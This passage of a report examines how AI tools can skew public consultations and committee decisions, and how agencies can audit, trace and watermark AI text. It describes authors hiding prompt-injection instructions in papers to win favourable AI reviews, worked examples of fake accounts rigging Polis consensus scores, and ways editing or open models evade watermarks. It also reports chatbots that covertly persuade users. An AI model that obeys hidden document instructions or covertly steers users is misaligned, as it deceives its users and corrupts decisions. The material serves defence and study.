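Spangher and colleagues also counted how often a model and a commenter agreed when both addressed the same point. Most models agreed most with government bodies and least with labour unions. GPT-4o mini, for example, agreed with government bodies 68% of the time and with unions 38%. The gap was smaller in newer models from the same company. It was 17 points for GPT-5 mini, while GPT-5 agreed with industry 68% of the time and with unions 61%. Telling a model to write as a particular kind of stakeholder did not reliably remove the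 skew. The models tested are no longer the latest, so an agency should repeat the test on the one it uses.

### Writing assistants with an opinion

A drafting tool can influence the person using it as well as the text. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that suggested how to continue and that the researchers had set to favour one side. People with the assistant were about twice as likely to argue for the side it favoured as people who wrote alone, and their answers to a later survey also moved in that direction.

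The later survey matters because people may accept a suggestion just to finish sooner. In *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues*, Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same shift in attitudes in two further experiments with 2,582 people, on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Most participants did not notice the bias, and warning them about it before or after they wrote did not remove the effect. The suggestions influenced participants more than similar arguments presented as ordinary text.

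In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher and colleagues used a task closer to a committee's work. About 300 Americans discussed political questions with a chatbot, and in one task acted as a mayor dividing a budget among services such as education and public safety. Those who talked to a politically slanted chatbot moved towards its position, even when that position conflicted with their own party's.

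None of these experiments tested officials who know a subject well and have to defend a decision to colleagues, and the effect on them could be smaller. Still, a disclaimer that "AI may be biased" is poor protection. Committee members would be safer writing down their provisional view and reasons before opening the assistant's draft, so they can see how their thinking changed.

### AI mediators

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker et al., 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system that helps small groups find a statement they can all support. Each member writes an opinion, and a language model drafts several group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines the predicted rankings to choose a winner. Members then criticise the winning statement, and the system produces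 a revised version in the same way.

In experiments with more than 5,000 people in the UK, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time. Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements reflected minority criticisms. The preference is modest, but unlike human mediators, the machine can serve many groups at once.

Agreement on a statement does not show that the process was fair or the statement correct. The system does not check facts, and members never speak to each other, so they may miss what they would learn by questioning an opponent. *Can LLMs advance democratic values?* argues more broadly that language models should be "kept well clear of formal democratic decision-making processes", although they could help with informal public debate.

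An operator could also steer the group without adding a fake member. If the drafting model never mentions an option, such as scrapping the scheme, the ranking cannot select it. Members can raise the option in their criticisms, but the same model writes the revision and could omit it again. Organisers can reduce this risk by publishing all the drafts and letting members rank them, instead of relying on predicted rankings.

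### Fake participants on Polis

Polis groups participants by how they vote, so fake participants can affect its results directly. To find statements with support in every group, the software estimates each group's chance of agreement as (agreements + 1) / (votes + 2) and multiplies these estimates to get a consensus score.

Suppose group A has 120 people and group B has 80, and everyone votes on a proposal to close a street to cars. In group A, 108 people agree, but in group B only 24 do. The score is 109/122 × 25/82, or 0.27. An operator now adds 50 accounts that copy group B's usual votes but support the closure. If the software puts them in group B, 74 of its 130 members agree, and the score rises to 0.51. If the accounts had copied group A instead, the score would have risen only to 0.28. Multiplying the two groups' results prevents one large group from manufacturing consensus by itself,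 but it also makes fake accounts more effective when the software places them in the group that opposes the proposal.

Blocking a consensus can be even easier. For example, a statement with 90% support in both groups scores 0.80. If 50 fake accounts vote differently enough to form a third group and all reject the statement, its score falls to 0.015 and it no longer counts as common ground, even though no real participants have changed their minds.

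Organisers should therefore publish the plain vote totals beside the consensus score and check whether the result stays the same when new or suspicious accounts are excluded. They should also look more closely at any group that appears on the last day and agrees on nearly everything, though its members may be as genuine as the cycling group's volunteers.

### Hidden instructions in peer review

Peer review is a committee decision based on written evidence, and an author can try to influence it by hiding an instruction in the paper, in white text or tiny letters, that tells any AI model to give a favourable review. A person reading the page sees nothing unusual, but a chatbot that receives the file may process the hidden text. In July 2025, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported finding such instructions in 17 preprints from authors at 14 institutions.

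Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, tested hidden instructions in papers submitted to an AI conference. Simple instructions raised the share of favourable AI reviews to as much as 100%. But many of the models recommended acceptance more than 95% of the time anyway, so the instructions could add little in those cases. This tendency to recommend acceptance would be a serious problem for a committee that relied on such reviews, even if no author hid instructions.

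Invisible text in a paper can influence a review only if the reviewer gives the file to an AI tool. The share of AI-written reviews at recent conferences suggests that a fair number of reviewers now do this. Someone could use the same method against an agency that runs attachments through an AI summariser. Staff can defend against it by comparing the extracted text with an image of the page, or by running text recognition on the image so that invisible words never reach the model.

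In 2026, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) used hidden instructions to catch reviewers who broke its rules on AI use. It had allowed one group of reviewers limited AI help and the other none. For each paper, the organisers picked two phrases at random from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in the file telling an AI model to include both in its review. There are about 14 billion possible pairs, so a reviewer would be extremely unlikely to use the right two by chance.

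The organisers reported finding 795 such reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use AI, and they rejected 497 papers connected with those reviewers. They also had people check the flagged reviews. The phrases are much stronger evidence than a text classifier's score, because the organisers knew in advance which ones to look for. But the method catches only reviewers who gave the marked file to a model that followed the instruction, and who then left the phrases in, so a review without them could still be AI-written. The phrases also cannot show whether the reviewer had read the paper or agreed with the AI's judgement.

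### Auditing a tool

An agency can test its own tool without access to the inside of the model. These five checks cover different stages of the process:

1. **Link every claim to its sources.** Each sentence of the summary should list the comments that support it, and staff should open enough of them to see whether they do. The tool should also list every comment that no sentence cites. The first list can expose invented or exaggerated claims, and the second can reveal omissions.

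2. **Repeat the work with another model.** Staff should also shuffle the comments, since the order can affect a summary. If the two versions disagree, a person should read the comments concerned. Agreement is weaker evidence, because models can share a bias, as all eight did in Kim and colleagues' study.

3. **Reverse the positions.** Staff take perhaps 50 comments and write a mirror image of each, with the same length, tone and quality of evidence but the opposite conclusion. A fair tool should give both sides equal space and similar wording. If it says that supporters "demonstrated" a benefit but opponents "feared" a cost, and keeps those verbs when the sides switch, it is favouring a position. Changing only the names and jobs tests for unequal treatment of commenters.

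4. **Have people re-read a random sample.** They should do this before seeing the tool's labels, to avoid simply accepting them. If 1% of 20,000 comments make a particular argument, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. But it has only a 1.5% chance of including a point made by just one person, like the trader's remark about the van count. Staff should therefore also read the comments that the tool labelled "Other" or "No Reason Given", and those least like the rest.

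5. **Keep logs.** The agency should save the original comments, the model's name and version, its instructions, all its outputs and every human edit, with the editor's name and the time. Caputo (2026), in *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, proposes making a similar file, a "Model and System Dossier", part of the official record whenever AI contributes to an agency's action.

If the first four checks find a tilt, the logs may show where it came from. In the trader's case, they could show that the tool proposed a theme called "errors in the traffic survey" and that someone deleted it the evening before the councillors received their briefing.

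## Testing whether the input changed the decision

Suppose the logs show that someone deleted the theme "errors in the traffic survey", and the council then passed the delivery ban by nine votes to four. The deletion kept a relevant fact from the councillors. But it changed the outcome only if at least three of the nine would have voted against the ban had they read about the van count, and nobody can observe how they would have voted. Finding that covert input steered a decision means comparing the actual decision with the one the same people would have made without that input, which researchers call the counterfactual.

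People who study ordinary lobbying have the same problem. *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord's chapter on public pressure campaigns, quotes the political scientist Potter, who for this reason calls discerning the influence of lobbying "a notoriously elusive exercise." The methods below all estimate indirectly what would have been decided without the input. How well they work depends mainly on how much discretion the decision-makers had.

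### Recounting without the suspect input

The effect of false votes is easiest to test when a count determines the decision. Suppose a city promises to fund whichever project gets the most online votes, and a playground beats a library by 5,200 to 4,100. The organisers then trace about 1,500 of the playground's votes to one operator. Without them the library would have won, and since the rule left no discretion, the false votes decided the result. The organisers don't need an exact figure, because removing any number of false votes above 1,100 makes the library the winner.

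Few public decisions follow automatically from a count of responses. Removing the suspect responses to the UK vaping consultation reversed the headline majority, but ministers were free to ignore that majority. A recount of this kind can show only what ministers would have read, not whether they would have decided differently.

With written comments, staff can instead check whether any argument disappears when the suspect comments are removed. Suppose 10,000 suspect emails about gas heaters contain five arguments. Confirmed residents and trade groups also made four of these, so the agency would have had to consider them anyway. The fifth, that salt air ruins heat pumps within a mile of the sea, appears only in the suspect emails. If the final rule exempts homes near the sea, staff can examine whether the emails influenced that exemption.

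### Tracing an argument into the final text

An investigator could trace the salt-air claim by putting the drafts of the rule in date order and finding when the exemption first appeared. If it was in a staff draft before the emails arrived, the emails did not cause it. If it appeared a week after they arrived, with a note citing corrosion, the emails probably did cause it, unless somebody made the same point in a meeting or a phone call. The agency's published explanation is useful but not conclusive, since officials can cite a comment to justify a change they already wanted.

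Some changes are also easier to get than others. *When Will They Listen?*, a Mercatus Center paper on US rules with large economic effects, found that comments led agencies to make changes on 42% of the issues raised. Requests for clearer wording succeeded more than half the time, and substantive requests significantly less often. An operator who asks for a definition and gets one has therefore shown little power over the agency.

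Software that compares the two texts can misjudge what changed. Replacing "within 30 days" with "within 90 days" alters one word and triples the time a company has to comply. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, encountered this problem in rules from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Their text-similarity program classified 58 of 116 much-discussed requirements as merely reworded. When the two researchers read the texts without seeing the program's answers, they put only 15 requirements in that category.

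### Comparing many rules

A researcher looking at a single rule has nothing to compare it with, but looking at many rules can show whether those that attract more comments change more. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 mass comment campaigns in 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. It recorded whether the agency mentioned each campaign in its response to comments and whether the final rule contained the changes the campaign wanted. The EPA cited campaigns less often than other comments. Its rules generally did not match what commenters had asked for, and they matched campaigns' requests least.

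Balla and colleagues conclude that legal duties outweigh politics, since campaign letters contain little that the agency has to answer. Judge-Lord objects to comparing campaign letters and technical comments as rivals, because one group may use both. An environmental group, for example, may send 50,000 form letters from its supporters to give more weight to a long technical comment from its lawyers.

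Judge-Lord therefore grouped commenters into coalitions and checked, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got what it wanted. There was little evidence that pressure campaigns directly made coalitions more successful. But members of Congress were more likely to get involved during a campaign, and coalitions with more legislators behind them did better. A campaign might therefore influence an agency through politicians even if agency staff ignore every letter. The comparison cannot establish whether this happens, because groups may choose to campaign when they already expect to win or lose.

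Fan and Yao looked at smaller units. A long rule contains many separate obligations, such as a deadline, an emissions limit or a duty to report, and most comments are about only a few of them. The study had three steps:

1. Software extracted each obligation from the proposed and final versions of EPA rules, and a language model checked the results.
2. A language model decided which obligations each comment addressed, and whether the commenter supported or opposed them.
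3. The text-similarity program classified each proposed obligation as unchanged, reworded, modified or dropped. The last three counted as revised.

The data came from 70,075 comments on 36 rulemakings, 29 of which yielded 12,243 proposed obligations. The EPA revised 69.0% of the obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. This looks like influence, but much of the gap could come from differences between rules. Consider two invented rules in which comments have no effect at all:

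| | Much-discussed obligations revised | Other obligations revised |
|---|---|---|
| Controversial rule | 32 of 40 (80%) | 48 of 60 (80%) |
| Routine rule | 5 of 10 (50%) | 195 of 390 (50%) |
| Both together | 37 of 50 (74%) | 243 of 450 (54%) |

The 20-point gap in the last row appears only because the controversial rule attracted most of the comments and was also revised more. When Fan and Yao compared obligations within the same rule, the odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for the much-discussed ones as for the rest. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so there may be a moderate effect or none.

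Commenters addressed only 684 of the obligations, and most revisions were to obligations that nobody had mentioned. Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made no clear difference. The EPA revised 62.3% of obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could be due to chance. These figures count any revision, whether or not it was the one commenters wanted, so they are a limited test of whether the agency gave way to them. Fan and Yao call all their results descriptive and make no causal claim.

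About a third of the comments that addressed an obligation were near-identical form letters, and counting each group of letters once did not weaken the main result. Nearly all the comments predate ChatGPT. If agencies ignored mass letters because they contained no usable argument, AI could make such campaigns more effective by supplying one. Evidence from petitions suggests that better writing may not be enough. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (2025) compared petitions from before and after a website added an AI writing tool. Human raters scored 417 of the petitions and found the later ones better written and more persuasive on average, but outcomes did not change. However, signing a petition is very different from revising a regulation.

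### Why numbers may count with an elected board

In a federal rulemaking, repeating an argument gives it no extra legal weight. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, in a passage that Judge-Lord quotes, said that a rough tally of comments might show public interest in a topic, but that the agency must decide "on the facts and the law". A court can overturn a federal rule if the agency ignored an important argument, but the fact that 20,000 people made the same argument would not be grounds for doing so.

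A city councillor on a regional board has a different incentive because she needs residents' votes. If 3,000 emails seem to come from her city, she may conclude that supporting the rule would lose her votes, even if she finds every email unconvincing. Fake emails could then change her decision by misleading her about how many residents care. Her inference is reasonable if the emails are real, since people rarely write to an air-quality board about something that doesn't bother them. Her staff could use a local poll or a public meeting to check whether residents oppose the rule.

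The EPA studies are limited evidence about elected bodies, because the EPA's staff have to write a reasoned response and do not stand for election. A finding that they pay little attention to mass letters does not mean that a board of local politicians would do the same.

### AI letters to state legislators

The best-known experiment on elected officials took place in 2020, two years before ChatGPT. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner describe it in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*. Students wrote left-wing and right-wing letters about gun control, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes. The researchers trained GPT-3 on these letters and had it write more. They then sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200 state legislators, alternating between human and AI letters, and counted the replies.

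Legislators replied to the AI letters almost as often as to the human-written ones, with an overall difference of only 2%. Reply rates were nearly identical on gun control and health care. The AI letters got slightly more replies on education, though the difference was not statistically significant. They got fewer on policing, reproductive rights and taxes, but the gap was only 4%. If these figures are percentage points and half of the emails were AI-written, chance would rarely produce an overall gap of more than about 1.1 points. The AI letters were therefore probably a little less convincing.

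A reply suggests that the office believed the sender was a real constituent. But it may be a standard paragraph from an assistant, and the experiment did not measure whether anyone changed a vote. Each legislator received only four or five emails, so the results concern the credibility of individual emails and don't show what effect a large number would have.

There seems to be no published replication with a newer model, which would probably produce a smaller gap because some of GPT-3's mistakes were obvious. One letter began, "My name is Rebecca Johnson, and I am a single father raising a daughter", which made at least one legislator suspicious.

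A repeat would also mean deceiving thousands of public officials again. Researchers could instead ask officials to take part in a study where they all read a briefing on an invented proposal. Half of them, chosen at random, would also read that 20,000 residents had written in against it. This would measure the effect of volume directly, though only on an imaginary vote. The study would need about 1,570 officials in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference.

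### Persuasion experiments

There is much stronger evidence that current AI models can change ordinary people's minds. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first three, people in the UK rated a policy on a 100-point scale, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points. AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did and 5.9 points more than the canvassers did. In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. AI raised the average donation by about 21p, and canvassers raised it by about 7p.

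AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it provided. It wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited AI's replies to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against it. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

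Among participants who answered again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But a board that votes the week after a campaign would be voting while the effect is still large.

However, an email is a single message rather than a conversation. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that a conversation was 41% more persuasive than a single message for GPT-4o, and 52% more for GPT-4.5. The reported differences of 2.94 and 3.60 points imply that a single message still moved opinion by about seven points. This was the immediate effect on survey participants, who had agreed to read the message.

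In everyday use the effect can be far smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. These effects were equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

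The covert chatbot could try to persuade people only when the topic came up, so its small effect may largely reflect how seldom people discuss economic policy with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into a debate. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) goes further and argues that the persuasive power measured in studies has not carried over to the real world at all. For public consultations, the lack of known cases is weak evidence of no effect, since hardly anyone has investigated whether a suspicious campaign changed a vote.

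Neither the 1-point nor the 21-point figure can be applied directly to a committee. On a board of 12, a 1-point shift would amount to 0.12 votes on average and a 21-point shift to about 2.5. But board members have staff and legal advice, hear from both sides and have to defend their votes in public. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, AI's advantage over human persuaders was smaller among people who knew more about the issue. The average also doesn't show whether an undecided member was swayed, and in a close vote that member may decide the outcome.

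The eight-week experiment and the emails also concealed different things. People in the experiment did not know that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. Anyone who opens an email headed "Vote no" knows what the sender wants, but not who the sender really is. The experiment is therefore a better model of a slanted assistant on a councillor's own computer than of 20,000 emails. Because all of these studies measure how persuasive arguments are, they don't measure the effect of how many people appear to have written in, which may have mattered more to the South Coast board.

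### Explaining the South Coast vote

The South Coast air board rejected the heater rules by 7 to 5 after receiving more than 20,000 emails, at least some of them apparently unauthorised. If one of the seven had voted for the rules instead, the vote would have been tied 6–6. The emails therefore prevented a majority for the rules only if they changed at least two votes.

The main evidence that the emails influenced the board comes from unnamed agency insiders. According to the Los Angeles Times report in Government Technology, they thought the emails had almost certainly done so, and pointed out that agenda items usually attract only a handful of comments. Insiders may have talked to members before the vote, so their opinion deserves some weight. But the unusual number of emails explains only why members would have noticed them. Staff who had spent nearly two years on the rules may also have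 found it easier to blame a fake campaign than to believe the rules had lost on their merits. The district's spokeswoman would not say whether the campaign had influenced the board.

Board members had other reasons to vote no. In the weeks before the vote, Bill Essayli, the US Attorney in Los Angeles, warned the board that his office would go to court to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances. The threat was credible because in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. A member could have believed that every email was fake and still voted no to avoid a lawsuit.

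Matt Klink, the consultant behind the emails, says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules. He has an interest in making the opposition look broad, but a city's formal position is easy to check. It might also weigh more with a local politician than emails from strangers. About 250 people joined the board's meeting on June 6, in person or online. Many opponents worried about the cost of upgrading their homes and the strain on the power grid, while supporters spoke about smog and rebuilding after the Los Angeles wildfires.

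These explanations partly overlap. Klink called the emails part of "a larger outreach effort", so the same campaign may have helped persuade some of the cities and business groups to oppose the rules. If a mayor opposed the rules after hearing from the campaign and then lobbied a board member, the campaign influenced the vote, but the emails may not have.

On the published evidence, the legal threat, local opposition and cost concerns could together explain the vote without the emails. The emails may still have made it easier for undecided members to vote no, but the claim that they decided the result is unproven.

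### Records and interviews that could settle it

The most useful evidence would show how each of the seven intended to vote before the emails arrived. Lobbyists and staff often keep an informal count of likely votes, and members may have told colleagues their position in writing.

| Evidence | Would suggest that the emails mattered | Would suggest another cause |
|---|---|---|
| Vote counts from before the campaign | At least two of the seven favoured the rules and later changed sides | All seven were already opposed |
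| Members' messages and calendars | They discuss the number of emails or how angry voters are | They discuss Essayli's warning or calls from mayors |
| Legal advice to the board | Lawyers thought the rules would survive a challenge | Lawyers warned that the district could lose |
| Recording of the June 6 meeting | Members who voted no cite the emails | They cite costs, the grid or their own city's position |

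The legal advice may be confidential, and a member's public reason may not be the real one. An investigator should therefore interview the seven separately and ask when they decided, and why, before mentioning the emails. The investigator could then ask whether they read any of the emails, whether an aide told them the total, and what they would have done if they had known that some of the senders denied writing them. Members have a reason to deny that fake emails fooled them, so messages from the time are better evidence than their memories. The aides who handled the inbox may be more candid.

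Officials' impressions have other limits. *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* reported no evidence of widespread harm, but it drew on 2020 interviews with staff at five federal agencies, who were not selected as a representative sample. Staff can describe how they handled comments they knew were false, but not the effect of false comments they thought were real.

Twelve members are too few to test whether those who received the most emails were the most likely to vote no. Suppose five of the six members with the most emails voted no, and only two of the other six did. If emails had no effect, a split at least that lopsided in the same direction would still occur about 12% of the time.

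The board sent the rules back to a committee, so it could vote on them again. A second vote would be more informative because the members now know about the doubts over the emails. If two of the seven members who voted no switched and said they had misjudged public opinion, that would be strong evidence that the emails had mattered. If all seven voted no again, the result would be harder to interpret, because they now have more reason to fear a lawsuit than they did at the first vote. In January 2026 the federal government sued two other California cities, Petaluma and Morgan Hill, over their gas bans.

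## Marking machine-made text at its source

Even complete records of the South Coast vote would not show whether AI wrote the emails. AI detectors can only judge that from style. An AI company can go beyond style by watermarking its model's text with a statistical pattern that it can later test for with a secret key. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic marked text when those emails arrived in June 2025. Both have since begun to, mainly because of a European law.

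### How the mark gets into the text

A language model picks each token at random from the likely ones, and often the choice hardly matters. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". A watermark uses many such choices to leave a pattern in the text.

The easiest version to follow comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland. Arize, a software company that hosted a talk by Kirchenbauer, summarises the method, which works roughly like this:

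1. Before each token, the software combines the secret key with the tokens just before it, and uses the result to divide the model's vocabulary at random into favoured tokens and the rest.
2. It slightly raises the probability of the favoured tokens, and the model then chooses as usual.
3. To test a text later, someone with the key recreates the division at each position and counts how many of the tokens were favoured.

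The division keeps changing, so "grey" may be favoured in one sentence and not in the next, and a reader notices nothing. A person writing without the key will use favoured tokens only as often as chance predicts. The test measures how far a text exceeds that:

*z* = (*g* − *yT*) / √(*Ty*(1 − *y*))

*T* is the number of tokens, *g* is the number of favoured ones and *y* is the share expected by chance. The numerator is the surplus of favoured tokens, and the denominator is the typical size of chance variation.

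Suppose half the vocabulary is favoured each time, so *y* is 0.5, and a model's text contains 65% favoured tokens. In a comment of 200 tokens, 130 are favoured instead of the expected 100, and *z* is 30/√50, or 4.2. In a comment of 40 tokens, 26 are favoured instead of the expected 20, and *z* is 6/√10, or 1.9. The last column shows how many human-written comments of each length would score at least as high by chance in a docket of 20,000.

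| Length | Favoured tokens | *z* | Human comments that would match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tokens (about 30 words) | 26 | 1.9 | About 810 |
| 100 tokens (about 75 words) | 65 | 3.0 | About 35 |
| 200 tokens (about 150 words) | 130 | 4.2 | Fewer than one |

At this strength, *z* reaches 4 after about 178 tokens, or 130 words, so an agency cannot judge a comment of one or two sentences this way.

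Short comments can still provide evidence when tested together. Pooling 500 differently worded emails of 40 tokens each gives staff 20,000 tokens to test. Even if only one email in ten carries the mark, the favoured share is 51.5% and *z* is again 4.2. That would be strong evidence that some of the emails are marked, but it would not show which ones.

Watermarking is also fairer than some detectors that judge style. Its false-positive rate comes from a calculation about random choices, so it should be about the same for an immigrant farmworker and a lawyer.

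### SynthID-Text

Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024. It is one of a family of methods that began with a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. These methods only replace the random number that would have decided the choice of word with one that depends on the key, so they do not make favoured words more likely overall.

SynthID-Text does this with a small tournament. Suppose the model gives "grey" a probability of 60% and "overcast" 40%. The software draws two candidates using those probabilities. Each possible word has a score of 0 or 1, determined by the key and the preceding words. The candidate with the higher score wins, and the software settles ties at random. The two candidates differ 48% of the time, and when they do, the winner has a score of 1 three times out of four. When both are the same word, its chance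 of having a score of 1 is one in two. On average, 62% of the chosen words have a score of 1, compared with 50% in human writing. Across all possible keys, "grey" is still chosen 60% of the time, as it would be without a watermark. The full system runs several rounds with more candidates, which strengthens the signal.

Factual text is harder to mark, by the same arithmetic. After "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", the model may give "Mathematica" a probability of 99%. The two candidates are then nearly always the same word, so the average falls to 50.5%. A technical comment full of figures, citations and legal terms would carry a weaker mark than a personal story of the same length.

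Google DeepMind tested SynthID-Text by using a watermarked model to answer some Gemini queries. According to Anthropic, the model's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no statistically significant difference from those of the unmarked model. In a separate controlled study, people who compared answers side by side saw no difference in quality. This is good evidence that a company can watermark text on a large scale without making it noticeably worse. However, user ratings don't measure how well the watermark survives editing.

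### Which services mark their text

Google already marks most of its AI-generated text with SynthID, Information Age reports. Anthropic's newer Claude models mark all the text they generate, anywhere in the world, including text obtained through Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services. Anthropic has also added the mark to many older models. The mark may be unreliable on six of these older models if a developer changes the settings that control how randomly the model chooses words, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*.

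OpenAI has been more cautious. Its system, textGrain, covers eligible ChatGPT and Codex text for users in the European Union, while business customers who reach the models through its programming interface can opt in anywhere, as Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI starts text watermarking in ChatGPT and Codex for EU users*, reports. Where the writer lives can therefore determine whether a comment is marked:

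| Tool used to write the comment | Writer in California | Writer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, supported model | Marked | Marked |
| Gemini | Usually marked | Usually marked |
| ChatGPT | Not marked | Marked if eligible |
| Campaign platform built on OpenAI's models | Only if the platform opts in | Only if the platform opts in |
| Model downloaded to the writer's own computer | Only if the writer adds a mark | Only if the writer adds a mark |

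An agency also needs someone to run the test. Anthropic's detector is in private preview for regulators, the police, news media, researchers and some others, so an air district could apply for access. OpenAI is giving access to researchers first. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

Each company has its own key, and its detector finds only its own mark. Staff who didn't know which model a commenter had used would have to try every company's detector. With five detectors, each with a false-positive rate of 1% and independent errors, about 4.9% of human comments would be flagged at least once, or 980 in a docket of 20,000 human comments. To reduce these false positives, staff would need a stricter threshold for each test, and would then miss more marked text.

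### Editing and translation

Editing can make a text watermark much harder to detect. By OpenAI's own figures, its test detects about 80% of watermarked 200-token passages at a target false-positive rate of 1%, but only 17% after someone changes a quarter of the words (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

The drop is steeper than the loss of a quarter of the words would suggest, probably because each token's favoured status depends on the tokens before it, so changing one token also spoils the test for the next few. Suppose the status depends on the previous four tokens, and an editor replaces a quarter of the tokens at random. A token then keeps its mark only if it and the four before it all survive, which happens 24% of the time (0.75⁵). In the 200-token example, the favoured share falls from 65% to 53.6%, and *z* falls from 4.2 to 1.0.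 If the editor instead rewrites one paragraph that makes up a quarter of the text, *z* falls only to about 3.2.

A longer text can make up for some of this loss. With scattered edits on that scale, *z* would reach 4 again at about 3,200 tokens, or 2,400 words. Unlike a homeowner's email, a trade association's comment may well be that long.

Honest writers can also produce marked text. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warns that press officers who use Claude only to clean up, translate or format their own drafts could mark them as AI-generated. Light proofreading seems unlikely to do this, because nearly all the words are the writer's and the few corrections may be too little text for the mark to be detected. But Anthropic confirms that a translation carries the mark, since Claude chooses every word. A warehouse worker who describes a hazard in Spanish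 and has Claude translate it into English would submit a fully marked comment, although every fact and opinion in it is the worker's.

### Models that anyone can run

Some companies publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so that anyone can run the models on their own computer. Watermarks like SynthID come from the software that chooses each word, not from the weights, and whoever runs the model controls that software. Google has released its text watermarking code for use with open models (InfoQ, 2026), but nobody can make a covert operator use it.

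The mark is therefore least useful against the people an agency most wants to catch. A contractor hired to produce 20,000 letters has good reason to pick an unmarked model. The mark is more likely to catch someone like a retired teacher who pastes in an answer from Claude and has probably never thought about watermarks. WITNESS (2026), a human rights organisation, named open-weight models as one of four areas where it wanted stronger requirements in the second draft of Europe's code on marking AI content.

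### Signed records for files

Images and other files can carry a different kind of mark called a content credential, a record stored with the file that can include which tool made it, when, and what changes followed. Content credentials follow an open standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) that camera makers and photo-editing software also use.

The company that makes the tool, rather than the person who uses it, signs the record. Its software condenses the file and the record into a short code and signs that code with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if someone has since altered the file or the record. A valid signature from Anthropic shows that Claude created or processed the file. It does not identify the user or show whether the picture is true.

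Credentials are easy to lose. OpenAI says they can disappear when people upload a file, change its format, resize it or take a screenshot. The problem is more basic with text, because credentials belong to a file and a web form receives only characters. Pasting a paragraph from a chatbot into a comment box therefore leaves them behind. A watermark in the choice of words would survive pasting.

Credentials could still help with attachments. Suppose a resident opposes a heat pump rule and submits a photo of a corroded unit. If the original file carries a valid credential from an image generator, staff have good reason to ask whether the unit exists. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer public tools for checking images. The agency has to keep the file exactly as it arrived, because converting the photo for publication could destroy the credential.

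### California's AI Transparency Act

California's law on marking AI content, the AI Transparency Act, does not cover text. It has applied since August 2, 2026, after the California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) postponed it from January. Companies that produce generative AI systems must put a hidden record in the images, video and audio those systems create or alter. The record must give the company's name, the system and its version, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free tool for reading the record.

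The legislature amended the act with SB 1000, which became law on September 30, 2026, and took effect at once. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, extends the act to systems of every size by removing a threshold of one million monthly users. It also drops the duty to offer users a visible label. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and every day counts as a new violation.

SB 1000 did not extend these duties to text. The act's definition of a generative AI system still mentions text, but the hidden record and the checking tool apply only to images, video and audio. According to LexBlog, lawmakers removed the word "text" from the operative provisions before the original act passed. The June version of SB 1159 would let agencies use the act's checking tools on public comments, but the tools would not help with 20,000 emails because they do not check text.

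### The European Union's marking rules

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark text, as well as audio, images and video, in a machine-readable way so that others can detect that AI generated or manipulated the content. The marking must be effective and reliable as far as is technically feasible.

All of this was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but the EU changed the date for older systems. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments that Cobalt, a law firm, dates to July 27, 2026, postponed several of the act's deadlines. Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, sets out the result for marking:

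- Systems that went on the market on or after August 2, 2026, had to comply from that day.
- Systems already on the market had until December 2, 2026.

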